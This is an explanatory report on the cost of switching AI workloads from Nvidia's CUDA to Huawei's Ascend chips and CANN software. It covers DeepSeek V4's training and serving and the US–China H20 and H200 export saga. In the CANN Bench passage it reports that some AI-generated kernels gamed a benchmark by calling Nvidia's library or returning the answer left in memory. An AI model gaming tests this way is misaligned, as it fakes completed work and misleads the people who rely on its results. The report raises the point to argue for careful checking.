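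A developer who leaves CUDA today has to rewrite code and give up well-tuned libraries. McMahon also stresses the loss of other users' help. Someone with a CUDA error will usually find that another programmer has already posted the solution, while Huawei's forums had little activity in early 2025. New PyTorch features reach CUDA first, and a change to PyTorch can break torch_npu without warning because PyTorch's automatic tests do not cover it. Bruegel puts Nvidia's profit margin on chips at 70 to 80 per cent. A margin that high gives customers a strong reason to look for alternatives, but it also suggests that leaving is hard.

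Huawei has tried several ways to make it easier to switch from CUDA. It sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek to rewrite their CUDA code, much as Nvidia had done for its early users. It built its own framework, MindSpore, but has also put a lot of work into supporting PyTorch, probably because few developers want to change frameworks as well as chips. It also supports ONNX, an open file format for finished models, so a company can train a model on Nvidia chips, export it to ONNX and run it on Ascend, although some PyTorch operations do not export cleanly. Exporting models this way helps companies move inference to Ascend, but they still train on CUDA.

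In August 2025 Huawei announced that it would open CANN's source code, and it has been recruiting Chinese laboratories and universities to contribute. Outsiders can now find and fix faults without waiting for Huawei. But CANN still supports only Ascend chips, so opening it makes Huawei's stack easier to join but no more compatible with Nvidia's.

Developers' complaints don't show clearly how much CANN has improved. McMahon quotes an intern who called working with the Ascend 910B "a road full of pitfalls" in February 2025, and a commenter who expected CANN to take until 2027 to mature. Both spoke before Huawei opened the code, and people who post about software tend to be those who had trouble with it. Bruegel wrote in June 2026 that the complaints were continuing, but its source was a Financial Times article from September 2024.

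A more recent paper, *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026), describes running two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 16 Ascend 910s. One version graded the safety of other models' answers, and the other answered questions about images. Yu had to apply twelve patches to Huawei's software and turn off several speed optimizations because they produced errors. Faults inside CANN's kernels sometimes crashed the service under load, so a separate program checked it every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary.

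The safety grader's total output peaked at about four simultaneous request streams and fell when Yu added more. Yu made these observations in live use, without a controlled comparison on Nvidia chips, and had chosen unusually demanding models. Both models eventually worked correctly, but Yu concluded that the engineering effort cost more than the hardware.

### Portable kernels and shared serving engines

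Many developers now write kernels in Triton, a Python-based language, instead of CUDA. A compiler for each type of chip translates the same Triton program into that chip's instructions. *Compiler-Grounded Hierarchical Diagnosis for LLM-Based Triton Kernel Optimization* (2026) cites an Ascend version of Triton that the Triton project hosts next to its main code. If enough kernels were written in Triton, the choice between CUDA and CANN would matter much less.

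*Triton for MTIA* (2026) provides the best available measurement of how well this works. Meta's engineers moved 16 Triton kernels from GPUs to MTIA, the company's own AI chip. Eleven ran well enough to use, though some had relied on behaviour that happened to work on GPUs but that Triton does not guarantee. The other five needed rewriting. Some needed only small changes and still ran on GPUs afterwards, but the most complex needed a separate version for MTIA. The proportions may differ for Ascend, but complex kernels are likely to be the problem there too. The experts kernel that the image-and-text model's developers had to replace was written in Triton.

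Tools built on Triton can also depend on CUDA. *How well does graph superoptimization transfer?* (2026) describes moving Mirage, a program that searches for faster ways to run a model's calculations, to Ascend. Mirage could already produce Triton code, but its installer required CUDA regardless of the user's chip. The developers had to fix this and add several common operations missing from its Triton output, including the softmax used in attention.

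TileLang, another Python-like language, gives developers more control over how a kernel divides up its data. *TileLang* (2025) describes a compiler that can turn one program into CUDA code, AMD's equivalent, or a general format used by many compilers. The compiler needs separate support for Ascend's explicit data transfers. Once it has that, a developer can keep the description of the calculation and change only the parts that tune it for each chip.

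Serving engines such as vLLM work at a higher level, accepting users' requests, grouping them and running the model. A company that uses vLLM can keep the same interface for its customers when it changes chips, but Huawei's plug-in for vLLM replaces large parts of the original, and Yu had to put the twelve patches into that plug-in. Because vLLM and the plug-in change quickly, a company using Ascend has to check its setup after each update and often repair it, which Yu calls a recurring "portability tax".

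### Number formats and tuning

Chips also differ in the number formats they support. A model's weights can take up 16, 8 or 4 bits each, and two formats of the same length can divide their bits differently. DeepSeek released V4 with 4-bit weights for most of the model and 8-bit weights for attention. The Ascend 950 supports 4-bit arithmetic, but the older 910 supports neither 4-bit arithmetic nor 8-bit floating point. Yu therefore ran the safety grader in a converted 8-bit form that took up about 300 gigabytes, roughly twice what the 4-bit weights would need. The larger format also slows decode, which depends on memory bandwidth.

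A chip's arithmetic units help only if the software supports them. AMD's MI355X supports 4-bit numbers, but AMD's software could not run DeepSeek-V4 in 4-bit form on release day. Converting a model to another format also changes how the chip rounds numbers, which makes it harder for an inspector to check one chip's results on another.

Tuning a model for one chip can make it run much faster, but most of that work is of little use on another chip. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute sped up post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Huawei's 910C system. With the public recipe the team started from, the chips did useful arithmetic at 11.67 per cent of their peak speed. The team raised this to 34.22 per cent by dividing the work differently among the chips and writing better kernels in AscendC, Huawei's kernel language.

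The team also found that Ascend ran ordinary matrix multiplication efficiently, keeping the Cube unit busy more than 90 per cent of the time, but was weak on DeepSeek's new form of attention, which looks up only selected tokens. That operation used about a tenth of the Vector unit's capacity because the chip spent most of its time finding and moving data. New model designs often include operations like this, for which nobody has yet written a fast kernel.

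AI systems may make this work cheaper. The Shenzhen team used an AI agent to tune its kernels, and *AscendCraft* (2026) presents a system that generates Ascend kernels through a simpler language. Such results need careful checking. *CANN Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI-written Ascend kernels, reports that some submissions to an earlier benchmark cheated by calling Nvidia's library instead of doing the calculation, while others computed nothing and returned the correct answer that the test had left in memory. Kernel tests written for Nvidia chips also had to be redesigned for Ascend, because CANN divides data and memory differently.

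### One model on several makers' chips

DeepSeek-V4 allows a rare comparison of chipmakers on the same model. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, SemiAnalysis, 2026) tracks the Pro version from its release in late April until early June. On Nvidia chips, vLLM and SGLang, another open-source engine, worked on the first day. On AMD's MI355X, the model produced only one or two tokens per second for each user, slower than most people read.

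By the 26th day, AMD's engineers had made it more than 100 times as fast on the same chips. Almost all of the gain came from replacing PyTorch's slow general-purpose operations with specialized kernels, many of them written in Triton or TileLang. Differences in software could therefore matter far more on release day than differences between the chips. Removing most of the disadvantage took less than a month, but it required a skilled team at the company that made the chip.

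Huawei did better than AMD at first. It published kernels and instructions for running V4 on Ascend on release day, and DeepSeek served part of its own traffic on Huawei chips from the start. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only Nvidia's stack had worked immediately. Shan and colleagues note that DeepSeek had designed V4 partly with Ascend in mind, which gave Huawei a head start. Shan and colleagues had not yet published results for Ascend and Nvidia on the same test, so it is uncertain how fast V4 runs on the Ascend 950 compared with an Nvidia chip. McMahon cites a report from DeepSeek engineers that the older 910C reached up to 60 per cent of the H100's inference performance. The 910C's peak 16-bit speed is 79 per cent of the H100's, so software may account for some of the shortfall.

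Huawei succeeded on release day with particular configurations it had prepared, which may explain why Yu still had trouble a few months later. Several of the faults appeared only when Yu split the image model's layers between two groups of chips, which Huawei's text-only reference setup did not do. A company that uses a popular model in the recommended way may therefore have few problems with Ascend, but a researcher trying something unusual may have many.

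Nvidia's software also failed in this comparison. Its serving engine, TensorRT-LLM, assumed a layer width of 4,096, while V4-Pro's is 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that reported the mismatch but didn't fix the cause, and for more than a week the engine produced invalid text unless users changed a setting. Shan and colleagues found and fixed the error. Users could run vLLM or SGLang instead, and this choice of engines is part of why CUDA is hard to leave.

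These cases give a rough idea of how much work it takes to switch chips. Moving a finished model with ordinary operations may take days. A model with new kinds of attention can take a chipmaker's engineers weeks, and The Next Web reports that DeepSeek spent months rewriting its core code for CANN. That is enough work to discourage casual switching, but a large company could probably return to Nvidia, especially if it had kept its CUDA version up to date. Epoch AI notes that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it. It also expects their growing use of Ascend to expose faults that Huawei can then fix, which would gradually weaken that preference.

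### More than two stacks

Neither country has a single software stack. Morgan Stanley expects Huawei to take 62 per cent of China's market for domestic AI chips in 2026, followed by Cambricon with 14 per cent and Baidu and Alibaba with about 5 per cent each. Moore Threads, Enflame and several others compete for the rest. These companies do not share CANN. Moore Threads has its own equivalent, MUSA, and a kernel tuned for Huawei's Ascend chips is of little use on Moore Threads hardware.

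Eight Chinese chipmakers announced support for DeepSeek-V4 at its release, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Four of them, including Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, supported only the smaller Flash version. Cambricon used vLLM, while Moore Threads, working with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, used the FlagOS software package. The announcements show that many Chinese chips can run the model, but AMD's first day showed that a chip can run a model and still be far too slow to use.

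The American side is also divided. Google has its own software for its TPUs, AMD has ROCm, and Amazon has a kernel language called NKI for its Trainium chips. An NKI kernel has to explicitly move blocks of data between memory and the chip and stay within the hardware's size limits. For matrix multiplication, *Axon* (2026) gives these limits as 128 elements in one dimension and up to 512 in another. Moving a CUDA kernel to Trainium is therefore much the same task as moving it to Ascend.

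In some ways Huawei's design is closer to Google's and Amazon's than to Nvidia's. Shan and colleagues compare Ascend's Cube unit to the matrix unit in Google's TPU, and note that the Ascend 950, the TPU and Trainium all have dedicated hardware for communication between chips. Moore Threads, another Chinese company, makes general-purpose GPUs like Nvidia's. The software boundaries therefore do not follow national ones. Without the differences in supply and the trade restrictions, Ascend would look like one more alternative to Nvidia.

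Fragmentation in the Chinese chip market could also keep Chinese developers closer to American tools. A developer who wants to run a model on Huawei, Cambricon and Moore Threads chips has a strong reason to write it in PyTorch, use Triton where possible and serve it through vLLM, all of which also support Nvidia. If Huawei came to dominate the Chinese market completely, developers would have less need for portable code and more reason to write directly for CANN.

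## DeepSeek's R2 and V4: why training has moved to Chinese chips more slowly than inference

DeepSeek has tried to use Huawei's Ascend chips for both training and inference, and seems to have had more success with inference. In 2025 it reportedly failed to train its R2 model on Ascend chips and used them for inference instead. Its V4 model ran on Ascend chips from the day it was released in April 2026, and by July a team in Shenzhen had post-trained V4 on them. But DeepSeek probably pre-trained V4 on Nvidia chips.

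### Why pre-training is harder to move

In pre-training, the chips repeat one cycle hundreds of thousands of times. They run the model on a batch of text, work backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, add up these changes (the gradients) across the cluster, and update the weights. V4-Pro, the larger version of V4, has 1.6 trillion weights and was trained on 33 trillion tokens of text, according to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Each batch held at most 94.4 million tokens, so training took at least 350,000 updates.

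Developers usually divide each training batch among groups of chips, with each group holding a full copy of the model. The groups have to combine their gradients before any of them can start the next batch. DeepSeek halved most of this traffic by sending gradients as 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, but a full set for V4-Pro still comes to about 3.2 terabytes.

A single failure can also stop the whole run. Suppose each chip fails once every five years on average. A cluster of 10,000 chips would then have a failure about every four hours, and engineers would have to restart the run from the last saved state. If the chips failed ten times as often, the cluster would average less than half an hour between failures and might make hardly any progress.

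Training includes a backward pass through the model, which requires kernels that a company only running models never needs. These can be much slower than the forward kernels. *SLAI T-Rex*, a paper from a Shenzhen team, reports timings for V4's attention on the Ascend 910C. In layers that compress every four tokens into one, the forward kernel took 4.17 milliseconds and the backward kernel took 24.3. In layers that compress 128 tokens into one, the times were 0.88 and 32.9 milliseconds. The backward pass normally needs only about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so most of the gap came from how the kernels used the chip.

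Rounding errors are another problem. Chips round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. These differences are usually harmless, but they can build up over many updates. V4's training was unstable, and its loss, the measure of how badly it predicts the next token, repeatedly jumped. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the layers that contain the model's experts. Going back to an earlier state helped only for a while. DeepSeek solved the problem by capping the values and, after a jump, temporarily using slightly older weights to choose the experts. It says it does not fully understand why this works.

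To track down such faults, DeepSeek wrote kernels that give the same result every time, down to the last bit. It also checked new kernels against hand-written CUDA versions. This work is harder on a less mature stack, because a jump in the loss could come from the model, a kernel or a faulty chip.

Training also takes far more memory than inference. With AdamW, a common method for updating weights, the chips keep a 32-bit copy of each weight and two 32-bit running averages for it. For V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion weights, that would add up to about 19 terabytes, compared with about one terabyte for the finished weights.

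### Why inference tolerates weaker chips

A finished model's weights no longer change, so copies of it don't need to exchange updates. A company can add capacity by running more copies, and the chips that have to work together form much smaller groups than in training. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how DeepSeek ran an earlier model on Nvidia's H800 in groups of 32 chips, or 144 for decode, the stage that generates output. Each chip in a decode group held only two of the model's specialised experts and one that every token uses.

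Failures also do less damage in inference than in training. If a chip breaks down, it disrupts only the requests its group is handling. When V4 generates text during post-training, DeepSeek saves each token as it appears, so another chip can read the saved tokens and continue after a breakdown. Yu used a watchdog program to restart an Ascend service when it crashed. Needing such a program would be a nuisance in inference, but in a large training run it could mean constant restarts.

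Operators can also split inference into separate jobs and run each on hardware suited to it, such as Huawei's 950PR for prefill and its 950DT for decode. Inference for DeepSeek's newer model, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), includes a third job, encoding images, and each of the three can run on its own set of chips. Training also has different stages, but they all have to finish before the next update.

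Old chips can therefore still be useful. Alauda's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W4A8)*, a software vendor's guide, describes running the smaller V4 model on eight Ascend 910B4 chips with 32 gigabytes of memory each. At 4 bits per weight, the model's 284 billion weights take up about 142 of the chips' combined 256 gigabytes. Alauda had to leave one optimisation off because a bug crashed long decode jobs.

DeepSeek designed V4 to store and read less data in memory. As a model generates text, it stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache and reads from it for every new token. With an input of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 10 per cent as much cache as its predecessor, V3.2, and 27 per cent as much arithmetic per token. This helps on any chip, but especially on chips with slow memory.

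### R2

R2 was meant to follow R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous. In August 2025 reports emerged that DeepSeek had not completed a successful training run for R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site. DeepSeek blamed unstable performance, slow links between chips and gaps in Huawei's CANN software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference.

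The explanation is plausible, because all of these problems do more damage in training than in inference. But it is second-hand, and it is hard to tell which problem mattered most without a chip count or a description of the failed runs. It also dates from before Huawei opened CANN's source code to outside developers, so it is better evidence about Ascend in early 2025 than about Ascend today.

### V4 on Ascend from the first day

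DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 and the official version of V4-Pro on 13 August, according to SemiAnalysis. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that, hours after the preview, Huawei announced that its Ascend 950PR and 950DT already supported the model. The 950DT was not due until late 2026, so for that chip the announcement meant the software was ready for future buyers. TrendForce adds that Huawei's older A2 and A3 lines could also run V4, and that Huawei provided example code for fine-tuning the model.

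DeepSeek warned that V4's capacity would be limited until Huawei's 950PR systems "ship at scale" in the second half of the year. It had too few chips for V4 inference, whereas its obstacle with R2 had been getting a training run to work at all.

The technical report gives one measurement that covers both Nvidia and Ascend chips. V4's experts are often on different chips, so a simple program has to wait for tokens to arrive before it can compute. DeepSeek combined the transfer and the computation in a fused kernel that handles the experts in small groups. While the chip computes one group, it receives data for the next and sends the results of the previous one. In DeepSeek's tests, this made general inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as good versions without it, and up to 1.96 times as fast for jobs where response time matters most.

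These figures compare two ways of programming a chip, so they do not show how close Ascend is to Nvidia. DeepSeek gave one range for both platforms and published the code for the CUDA version.

The same analysis helps explain why Huawei's slower links matter less in inference. DeepSeek calculated that V4-Pro's expert traffic need not slow a chip down as long as the chip performs no more than 6,144 operations for each byte it can send. At peak speed, a 910C in Huawei's CloudMatrix system performs about 1,950 operations per byte, so it has bandwidth to spare for this traffic. Training adds other kinds of traffic.

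### Which chips DeepSeek used to pre-train V4

Accounts of V4's training differ. Reuters reported in February 2026 that a senior American official said DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States did not allow it to buy. The official did not explain how the government had reached that conclusion. Tom's Hardware calls V4-Pro the first DeepSeek model "built around Ascend from the outset". That could mean that DeepSeek trained it on Ascend, or only that DeepSeek designed it to run well on Ascend and trained it on other chips.

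DeepSeek's account of V4's pre-training gives token counts, batch sizes and learning rates, but not the type of chip, the number of chips or the training time. DeepSeek disclosed more about V3, which it said it trained on 2,048 H800s.

The technical details in *DeepSeek-V4* suggest that DeepSeek trained the model on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek based V4's training software on V3's, and refers to an existing training framework that uses 8-bit floating-point numbers, which Huawei's 910 chips cannot handle. Huawei's 950PR can, but it almost certainly came out too late for a model that had to finish pre-training and post-training by April. DeepSeek also describes its kernels in terms of Nvidia's hardware and tools, and wanted results to match exactly between pre-training, post-training and inference. The section on post-training refers to "our GPU cluster", while the paper calls Huawei's chips NPUs.

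DeepSeek may still have used Ascend for experiments or some of the post-training. Its Nvidia chips could have been older H800s, chips rented abroad, or the Blackwells that the American official described. The evidence that Ascend was not the main pre-training chip is much stronger than the evidence that DeepSeek used Blackwells.

### Post-training V4 on Ascend

In July 2026 Huawei and three research institutions in Shenzhen announced that they had post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. They updated all of the model's weights, whereas many developers train only a small add-on to save computing power. The chip count comes from the Shenzhen city government. Tom's Hardware was sceptical because the announcement included no benchmarks, running time or measure of efficiency.

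*SLAI T-Rex*, which appears to describe the same project, fills some of these gaps. The team trained V4 to turn written planning problems, such as scheduling staff or routing deliveries, into programs that solve them. V4-Pro's average score on four sets of such problems rose from 70.16 to 77.33 per cent.

Its measurements show where the time went. Communication took up 52.2 per cent of the time that the chips spent running kernels:

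| Reason for communication | Share of communication time |
|---|---|
| Combining partial results and gradients | 48.4% |
| Passing work between groups of layers | 36.7% |
| Sending tokens to experts and back | 14.5% |
| Other | 0.4% |

Expert traffic, which is also the main traffic in inference, took up little of it, which the team credits to Huawei's fast links. Most of the rest came from work that is specific to training or much heavier in training than in inference. Part of the time for passing work between layers was spent waiting, because some groups of layers had more computation than others.

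Memory was also tight. Each processor had 64 gigabytes, and the team used up to 54.6. It therefore rejected a scheduling method called DualPipeV, which hides more of the expert traffic but keeps two sections of the model on each processor. It also moved the running averages and the 32-bit weights into the servers' ordinary memory, and fetched each piece while the chips updated the previous one.

Ascend had no fused kernel for the calculation in which DeepSeek caps extreme values, so the team wrote one, which made the forward calculation 8.9 times as fast and the backward calculation 3.3 times as fast. The backward kernel for attention was harder to improve. The team's AI agent cut that kernel's running time from 24.3 to 20.1 milliseconds, which was still five times as long as the forward kernel took.

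The project is good evidence that Ascend can handle this kind of post-training, but much weaker evidence that it can handle pre-training. In the stability test described in most detail, the team trained the smaller V4-Flash on 128 Ascend processors for 800 updates without an invalid result. That run covered at most 840 million tokens. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens, about 38,000 times as many, so the test could easily have missed faults that appear only after weeks of training or in much larger clusters.

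The Shenzhen team also trained the model on prepared examples. Many developers now do much of their post-training with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and the chips then adjust its weights to favour the better ones. Writing the answers is inference, so a company could do that part on Ascend and the updates on Nvidia. But the two makes of chip would round numbers differently, so the model that wrote the answers would no longer quite match the one being updated. DeepSeek made some effort to avoid such mismatches.

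### Models trained wholly on Chinese chips

Other developers say they have trained models entirely on Chinese chips. Huawei has the strongest claim. In 2025 it reported that it had pre-trained Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion weights, on 8,192 Ascend chips, and later Pangu Ultra MoE, with 718 billion weights, on about 6,000.

A common rule of thumb makes it possible to compare these runs with V4:

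training operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its weights for each token, so its pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Pangu Ultra uses all of its weights for every token and was trained on 13.2 trillion tokens, which took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If Huawei's account is right, Ascend chips had completed a run slightly larger than V4-Pro's a year before V4 came out.

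The supply of chips would not have prevented it either. Ten thousand Ascend 910Cs, a small fraction of Huawei's yearly output, could do V4-Pro's pre-training in about six weeks at the 34 per cent of peak speed that the Shenzhen team reached, or in about four months at the 12 per cent the team started from. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that a cluster of 10,000 chips is as efficient as a much smaller one and never stops.

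Other companies' claims are harder to compare. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, said in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator with about 16 billion weights, entirely on Huawei hardware, but did not say how many chips it used. iFlytek says it also trained Spark X1, a reasoning model with about 70 billion weights, entirely on Huawei hardware. iFlytek and Huawei opened a cluster of 10,000 Ascend chips in 2023, though iFlytek may not have used all of them for this model. Both models are far smaller than V4-Pro.

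Unlike DeepSeek, Huawei could also design Pangu around its own chips and have the people who wrote CANN fix whatever broke. DeepSeek keeps changing its model designs, and each new kind of attention needs new kernels for both the forward and backward passes. So pre-training on Ascend is possible, but for an outside developer with an unusual model it may still take too long to be worthwhile.

### How far each workload has moved

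DeepSeek's next large investment in Huawei hardware is for inference. On paper, the 160,000 Ascend 950DTs planned for its data centre in Inner Mongolia would have the memory bandwidth of 80,000 Nvidia B300s but the 4-bit computing power of only about 24,000. This ratio of bandwidth to computing power suits decode but is poor for pre-training.

Even so, 160,000 of them have about the same combined peak speed as 80,000 H100s, which Barnett estimates could be enough for a frontier training run. If Huawei's software becomes reliable enough, DeepSeek could use part of the site for training without buying more chips.

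So far, inference has moved to Chinese chips. DeepSeek can serve V4 on Nvidia or Huawei chips, and its use of Huawei's is limited mainly by how many Huawei can deliver. Post-training has begun to move too, but pre-training has moved only at Huawei and a few companies that work closely with it. DeepSeek still appears to depend on Nvidia for pre-training. American chip controls can therefore still make it harder for a Chinese laboratory to create a frontier model, but they do much less to stop it from running one.

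## The H20 and H200: sales that both governments opened and closed

The United States has twice let Nvidia sell China a chip it had previously barred, first the H20 in July 2025 and then the much more powerful H200 that December. These decisions are the closest thing to a test of whether the two stacks would stay separate without American restrictions. Few chips arrived either time, largely because the Chinese government discouraged or limited purchases, but Chinese companies kept ordering millions of Nvidia chips.

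### The H20

The H20, which Nvidia had weakened for export, still sold well in China because it had fast memory and ran CUDA. In April 2025 the US government stopped the sales. Nvidia at first expected to write off $5.5 billion (Morales, *Nvidia reportedly halts RTX 5090D deliveries in China*), but later recorded a charge of $4.5 billion (TechRadar, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia’s China market share fallen to zero*, 2025).

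The US government allowed the sales again in July, and in August it announced that it would take 15 per cent of the proceeds. John Moolenaar, the Republican who heads the House committee on China, objected that the H20 was far better than anything Huawei could make in quantity. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* (2025) describes his alternative, a limit on the performance of exported chips that would stay just above that of China's best mass-produced chip.

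Sales did not recover after the ban was lifted. Nvidia sold no H20s to customers in China between May and July, and only about $50 million worth in the next quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025). In its last full financial year before the ban, it had earned $17 billion in China from all its products. But Chinese companies could not buy freely. Officials had claimed that the H20 might contain a backdoor, and in September they barred the largest technology companies from buying Nvidia chips.

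### The H200

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the US government would take 25 per cent of the sales. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more memory. Nvidia planned to charge about 25 per cent more for eight H200s than for eight H20s, which have roughly one-sixth of the performance, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million H200s, but Nvidia had only about 700,000 in stock.

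The Commerce Department wrote the new policy into its rules in January 2026. It had presumed that it would refuse licences, but would now consider each application separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. A company could send China at most half as many chips as it shipped to American customers, and its exports could not reduce American supply. Buyers had to have their own compliance checks, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

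Beijing was meanwhile deciding how many H200s to let in. Officials from two ministries asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they needed, and considered making them buy Chinese chips as well, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. By July 2026, officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but should use Chinese chips first for inference. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), Beijing approved imports case by case, and each company had to keep most of the H200s that the US allowed it to buy outside the mainland.

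Far fewer chips reached the mainland than Chinese companies had ordered or Washington had approved:

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Chinese orders for H200s, December 2025 | More than 2 million |
| American licences requested, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million, including AMD chips |
| American licences approved in the same period | 879,868, including AMD chips |
| Chinese import approvals expected in July 2026 | Possibly fewer than 200,000 |
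| H200s held in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| H200s that had reached large internet companies by then | About 10,000 each for several companies |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee took the unusual step of publishing the licence figures in November 2026. Nvidia had approval to send 75,000 H200s to each of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). The committee's records still marked these orders as "not shipped". *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments* (Hindustan Times, 2026) adds approvals of 43,000 chips for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

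The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with other evidence. It comes from two unnamed people cited in a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). For the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. At the planned price of about $27,000 each, that would buy about 89,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost about $16 billion. Nvidia may still have owned most of the chips in Hong Kong, or the number may be too high.

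On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, though Washington had tightened its rules on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips the day before. Nvidia's decision ended a trade that Beijing had already kept small. China had refused most of the H200s, as Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, pointed out in UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*.

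### Why estimates of Nvidia's market share differ

Published estimates of Nvidia's share of the Chinese market range from about 40 per cent to zero. They cover different periods and count different things.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave the lowest figure in October 2025, when he said the company had gone from 95 per cent of the market to zero. He was describing what Nvidia could sell then under the American and Chinese restrictions. Nvidia earned $11.3 billion in China over the first nine months of its financial year, but that covered all its products and included H20s sold before the April ban. Chinese companies still had the Nvidia chips they had bought in earlier years.

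The brokerage Bernstein estimates that Nvidia's market share was about 40 per cent for the whole of 2025, roughly level with Huawei's, and has forecast 8 per cent for Nvidia and 50 per cent for Huawei in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. The forecast looks reasonable if Bernstein measures the market by value. Huang has put China's AI market at $50 billion, and 8 per cent of that is $4 billion, compared with the $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold in a single quarter.

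The research firm IDC has a much higher figure for 2026, with Nvidia at 34 per cent of shipments in the first half of the year and Huawei at 28 per cent, according to the Czech technology site Lupa.cz. Nine of eleven Chinese suppliers gained share. In a count of shipments, a cheap workstation card counts as much as an H200. Nvidia told shareholders in the middle of the year that the H200 had not yet produced any revenue in China, so the Nvidia shipments IDC counted were probably mostly weaker cards, older stock and chips that arrived through intermediaries.

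IDC's figure is therefore compatible with Bernstein's. Nvidia can account for a third of the units that reach Chinese buyers but a much smaller share of the money they spend on AI chips. Neither figure measures computing power, which matters more for training.

### Six million workstation cards

In autumn 2026 Chinese companies ordered millions of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card that Nvidia could sell them without an American licence. Workstations are powerful desktop computers used by engineers and designers. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of the cards at about $11,400 each, mainly for inference, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Chinese customers ordered about 6 million cards in total, worth some $70 billion, The Standard (2026) reported.

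The card is a poor substitute for an H200. It has 84 gigabytes of ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM, and it performs similarly to the RTX 6000D, an earlier card for China that lacks Nvidia's NVLink connection. Tom's Hardware's *Exploring the RTX Pro 6000D, Nvidia's China-only GPU* explains that such cards exchange data at about 64 gigabytes per second, compared with about 900 over NVLink. A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes, more than one card can hold, so the slow link would hamper even inference on a medium-sized model, and it would hamper training a large model far more.

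A year earlier, major Chinese companies had shown little interest in the RTX 6000D. It cost about $7,000, while gaming cards that did the same work faster were available unofficially for half as much. Buyers also hoped that Washington would soon allow better chips, and Beijing's order to stop buying from Nvidia probably put some of them off. By October 2026 those hopes had faded and the price of the RTX 6000D in China had doubled. Chinese companies now badly wanted degraded chips, although Huang had said in December 2025 that China would not accept them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia’s CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025).

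The orders probably overstate real demand. Nvidia warned its partners that they might get only 5 to 10 per cent of what they asked for, which gives every buyer a reason to over-order. Deliveries will certainly be much smaller. Chinese developers expected tens of thousands of cards over the following few months and 700,000 in total by the end of 2027 (Stockton, 2026, *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*). Even 700,000 cards would be worth only about $8 billion. Beijing could also still block the cards, as it did with Nvidia's chips in 2025.

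The shortage of AI chips also makes it hard to tell whether Chinese companies would choose Nvidia's chips over Huawei's if both were plentiful. At the end of October, an unofficial server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times as much as a year before, but Huawei's chips were also scarce and rising in price. The orders do show that Chinese companies will still build on CUDA when they can, even for the inference work that Beijing wants them to do on Chinese chips.

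### The argument over dependence

Huang argues that sales keep China dependent on American technology, while bans force Chinese companies to develop replacements. He made the case again in prepared remarks for House committees on 1 December 2026, arguing that restrictions give Huawei a protected home market where it can set its own technical standards before selling abroad. IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'* reports that he compared this with 5G mobile networks, where he thinks the United States let China take the lead. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI when Trump approved the H200, had also warned that if Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years, America would have lost.

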